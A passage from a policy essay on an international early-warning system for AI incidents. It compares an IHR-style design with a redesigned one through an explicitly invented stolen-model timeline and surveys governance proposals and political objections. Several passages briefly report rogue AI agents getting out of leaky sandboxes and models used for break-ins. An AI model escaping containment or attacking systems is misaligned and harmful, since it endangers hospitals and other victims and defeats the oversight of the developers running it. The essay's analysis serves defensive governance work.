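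The last row depends on help that most victims don't have. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months and names hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter asks frontier companies to give defenders access to their most capable response models during major incidents, along with money, training and hands-on support. Such access would have helped Hugging Face, whose first attempts to analyse the July attack were hindered by the safeguards on commercial models. The letter also asks governments to improve how they share threat information, so companies that would have to report to an alert system are already asking for part of one.

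Copying the health system also means copying its weaknesses. WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, convened its committee and published regular situation reports, but governments responded very differently. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, while China imposed mandatory quarantines and tried to eliminate the virus. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that WHO lacked the enforcement powers to coordinate the response. They also blame disputes over the origin of the virus, which are a reason to keep accusations out of early AI notices.

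Most of these failures came after the alarm, though the Lancet Commission, an expert review that Wilkinson and colleagues cite, also found a lack of transparency. An AI alert system might depend less on cooperation between governments in the common case where an incident involves a hosted model, because a single developer can switch the model off whatever other governments decide. The developer can't switch off a model that someone else is running from stolen weights, so weight theft is a harder test of the design.

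### A stolen model, hour by hour

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The case and the times below are invented. The unchanged system is the IHR with "AI incident" in place of "disease", an international AI body in place of WHO, and every other duty and deadline the same.

| Hour | Event | Unchanged copy of the IHR | Redesigned system |
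|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The thief finishes copying the weights | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| 8 | The developer's software flags a large transfer | The developer investigates | The developer closes the thief's access, and its 24 hours begin |
| 12 | Engineers suspect a theft | The developer waits for proof | The developer sends its government a short early warning |
| 16 | The thief is looking for hardware | No notice | The government sends every state a protective notice |
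| 20 | Engineers confirm the theft | The developer tells its government, which has 48 hours to assess the report | A second notice changes "suspected" to "confirmed" |
| 48 | The thief has the model running and makes the first break-in | Officials are still assessing | Defenders have had 32 hours to prepare |
| 54 | A hospital abroad finds an intruder | Its government treats the attack as an ordinary hack | The hospital's traces go into a shared feed, and other organisations search for them |
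| 68 | Attacks continue | Assessment must end; the government has 24 hours to notify | Members keep exchanging traces |
| 80 | Attacks continue | No notice | The developer's fuller report is due |
| 92 | Attacks continue | The notice is due, and the body receives it in confidence | Members keep exchanging traces |
| 104 | Attacks continue | The body has consulted the government and warns other states | Members keep exchanging traces |

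At one break-in an hour, the thief could get into 56 organisations before the unchanged system warned anyone abroad. Under the redesigned system, all 56 would receive a warning well before the first attack, if their governments passed it on. If a quarter of them followed the advice in time and it worked, that would prevent at most 14 break-ins, and fewer if the thief moved on to other targets.

The protective notice at hour 16 would tell organisations to install any outstanding updates, turn off remote access they don't need and watch for unfamiliar accounts. The developer probably knows from its own tests which unpatched flaws the model is good at finding. It shouldn't send a list of these flaws to nearly 200 governments, since anyone who obtained the list could exploit them without the model. It could privately tell each software maker about the flaws in that maker's products, though few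 makers could produce a fix within 32 hours.

The developer could also give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the stolen file to look for on their computers. This would catch only a careless thief, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint completely but barely affects how the model behaves.

The comparison somewhat understates how fast the unchanged copy could be, because its column assumes the government takes every hour the rules allow for assessment and notice. A conscientious government could notify the body at hour 21. The body could then warn other states almost at once, since Article 11 lets it share a notice when control measures are unlikely to work, and nobody can recall a stolen file. Other states would get the warning at about hour 24, only eight hours later than under the redesigned system. But the IHR put no duty on the developer, and a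 developer in California might not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

Some changes to the story would defeat both systems. If the developer's software failed to detect the transfer, and an engineer found it in old logs two months later, the warning would come long after the first attacks. If the developer was training the model for its country's armed forces, the government might order it to say nothing. The redesigned system would still require the protective notice, but no other state could know that the government had broken the rule. In that case the first two premises do compound. The best protection may then be the hospital at hour 54, which can report what it sees without anyone's permission.

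### What governments and experts have proposed

Several proposals already cover parts of this design. The letter from about 400 scientists calls for an international body with containment standards and an incident registry, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to draft crisis agreements in advance. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Zhang and colleagues describe China's domestic framework.

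| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | How fast | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter | Not stated | A new international body | No deadline stated | The signatories say voluntary commitments aren't enough |
| Just Security | Safety institutes and regulators | Their counterparts abroad | 24 to 48 hours | Binding, with a minimum duty to respond |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Companies, then states | Governments, then other states | When an incident crosses a "red line" | Depends on the agreement that states adopt |
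| Finnish–Norwegian call | Governments and regional organisations | Each other | No deadline | A political statement |
| China's framework | Providers of generative AI services | Chinese authorities | "Swiftly" | Guidance, alongside binding rules |

The Just Security proposal is the only one that gives a deadline in hours. Its network would include institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and would add China. Australia isn't on the list, so the network as described wouldn't have had to warn the victim of the Medicare breach. The institutes would also have had no information to share about the breach until OpenAI told one of them.

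Just Security uses the sexualised images that Grok produced to argue for its proposal, but the case doesn't fit very well. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, French authorities raided the offices of the social network X, and a Brazilian prosecutor gave X five days to act. The article itself says the major jurisdictions responded within days. They already knew about the harm, so a faster exchange of data would have added little. They lacked a common response, and xAI ended up blocking the images only where they were illegal. The article's proposed minimum duty to respond addresses that gap more directly than data exchange does. The article also says notification agreements could start within months without a new treaty body, which seems optimistic for anything that legally obliges a regulator to act.

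The scientists' public registry of past incidents could make thresholds easier to set by showing how often each kind of incident happens, but it couldn't warn anyone in time. Publication might make companies slower to report, so the details should probably stay confidential for a while. The letter's containment standards could matter more than its registry. They would at first require developers to keep advanced models on computers with no connection to outside networks, which would prevent some incidents.

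The Finnish–Norwegian call asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and asks UN members to "explore" a new institution. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not represented among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. Its sponsors haven't decided where to house the institution. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but doesn't want countries to reject the idea just because of the UN connection, according to DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre,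 hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up because they are more focused.

A commentary in IPS Journal says the call should go further and add mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism like the one Washington and Beijing are discussing. It also raises a practical problem for any network of contact points. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, works because its members have roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the commentary says those ministries can't investigate or punish companies. A warning might therefore reach a powerful regulator in one country and an adviser with no authority in another. National cyber agencies would be reasonable contact points to start with, since many already respond to attacks.

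Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to accept binding rules only after a crisis, so they suggest drafting the text in advance. Their example is the amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, which had a draft text years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. An AI agreement would need fixed core duties, parts that states could adapt to the type of crisis, and existing bodies that could enforce it. It would also need red lines, such as AI help with designing biological weapons, that trigger reporting as soon as an incident crosses them. This plan is sensible for a treaty but not for notification alone, because states would have no duty to warn when the first crisis began. States could test the contact list and the short form on small incidents now.

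China's framework shows what the national layer could look like. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee set out four phases for providers, who prepare, watch for warning signs, respond to incidents, and then recover and review how they did. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so the claim that nobody can set a threshold is too strong, though another government might not place the same incident on the same level. Zhang and colleagues note that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Nothing in the framework, as they describe it, requires China to warn other countries, but an international duty to warn could begin at one of the upper severity levels.

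### Washington, Brussels and Yann LeCun

The most serious political objection comes from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. President Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he also said "we have to watch it", referring to the technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," IPS Journal reports.

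These statements apply mainly to wider regulation, such as licences, limits on training or inspections by a UN agency. A protective notice involves none of these. The administration has agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, so it doesn't object to every kind of notification. Kratsios's remark is a fair warning against writing detailed technical rules too early, but incident reports are one of the main ways officials could learn what they don't understand.

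The American objection does apply to a treaty that would force American companies to report to a foreign body. Designers could avoid some of that objection by having companies report to their own government, which would then send the short notice abroad. Washington would keep control of the details, but it could also withhold the notice, which is the weakness in the second premise. No design that Washington is likely to accept would remove that weakness completely.

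The European objection is milder. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to CNA. She has some grounds for confidence, since the Commission has sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She also expects countries that now refuse to regulate AI to change their minds very soon, because serious incidents are likely without guardrails.

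If Virkkunen is right, Europe may not need a new international regulator, but her claim applies to notification only inside the EU. The Act requires developers to report to European authorities, and its definition of a serious incident leaves out most near misses. A hospital in Kenya gets no warning from a report that stays in Brussels. Virkkunen doesn't seem to think Europe can manage alone, since in August she stressed the need for international cooperation (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for shared reporting.

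Yann LeCun doubts that the incidents show what many people think they show. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to Constantin (2026), in *I think he’s completely deluded*, LeCun blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models. Unlike Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, he didn't sign the scientists' letter, but it partly supports his view. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

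If LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents, they are weak evidence for pausing AI development or fearing extinction, but they are still worth reporting. Engineering failures are often the easiest kind to learn from, because other companies can look for the same fault and fix it. An early warning about Anthropic's break-ins could have prevented Google's, whether or not either model was dangerous in itself.

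Someone who agrees with LeCun could still argue that ordinary engineering failures should be reported through ordinary cyber channels, and that a separate AI body would waste money. This is a good argument against building a large new agency. Existing cyber agencies could run the contact points if governments also required reports of near misses and of incidents with no outage or stolen data, which many cyber rules leave out.

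The signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call could begin on that basis without waiting for the United States to sign on. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU. If EU law allowed it, the European AI Office could turn the reports it receives from developers into short protective notices for the other 12. Existing duties would cover American developers that sell in Europe.
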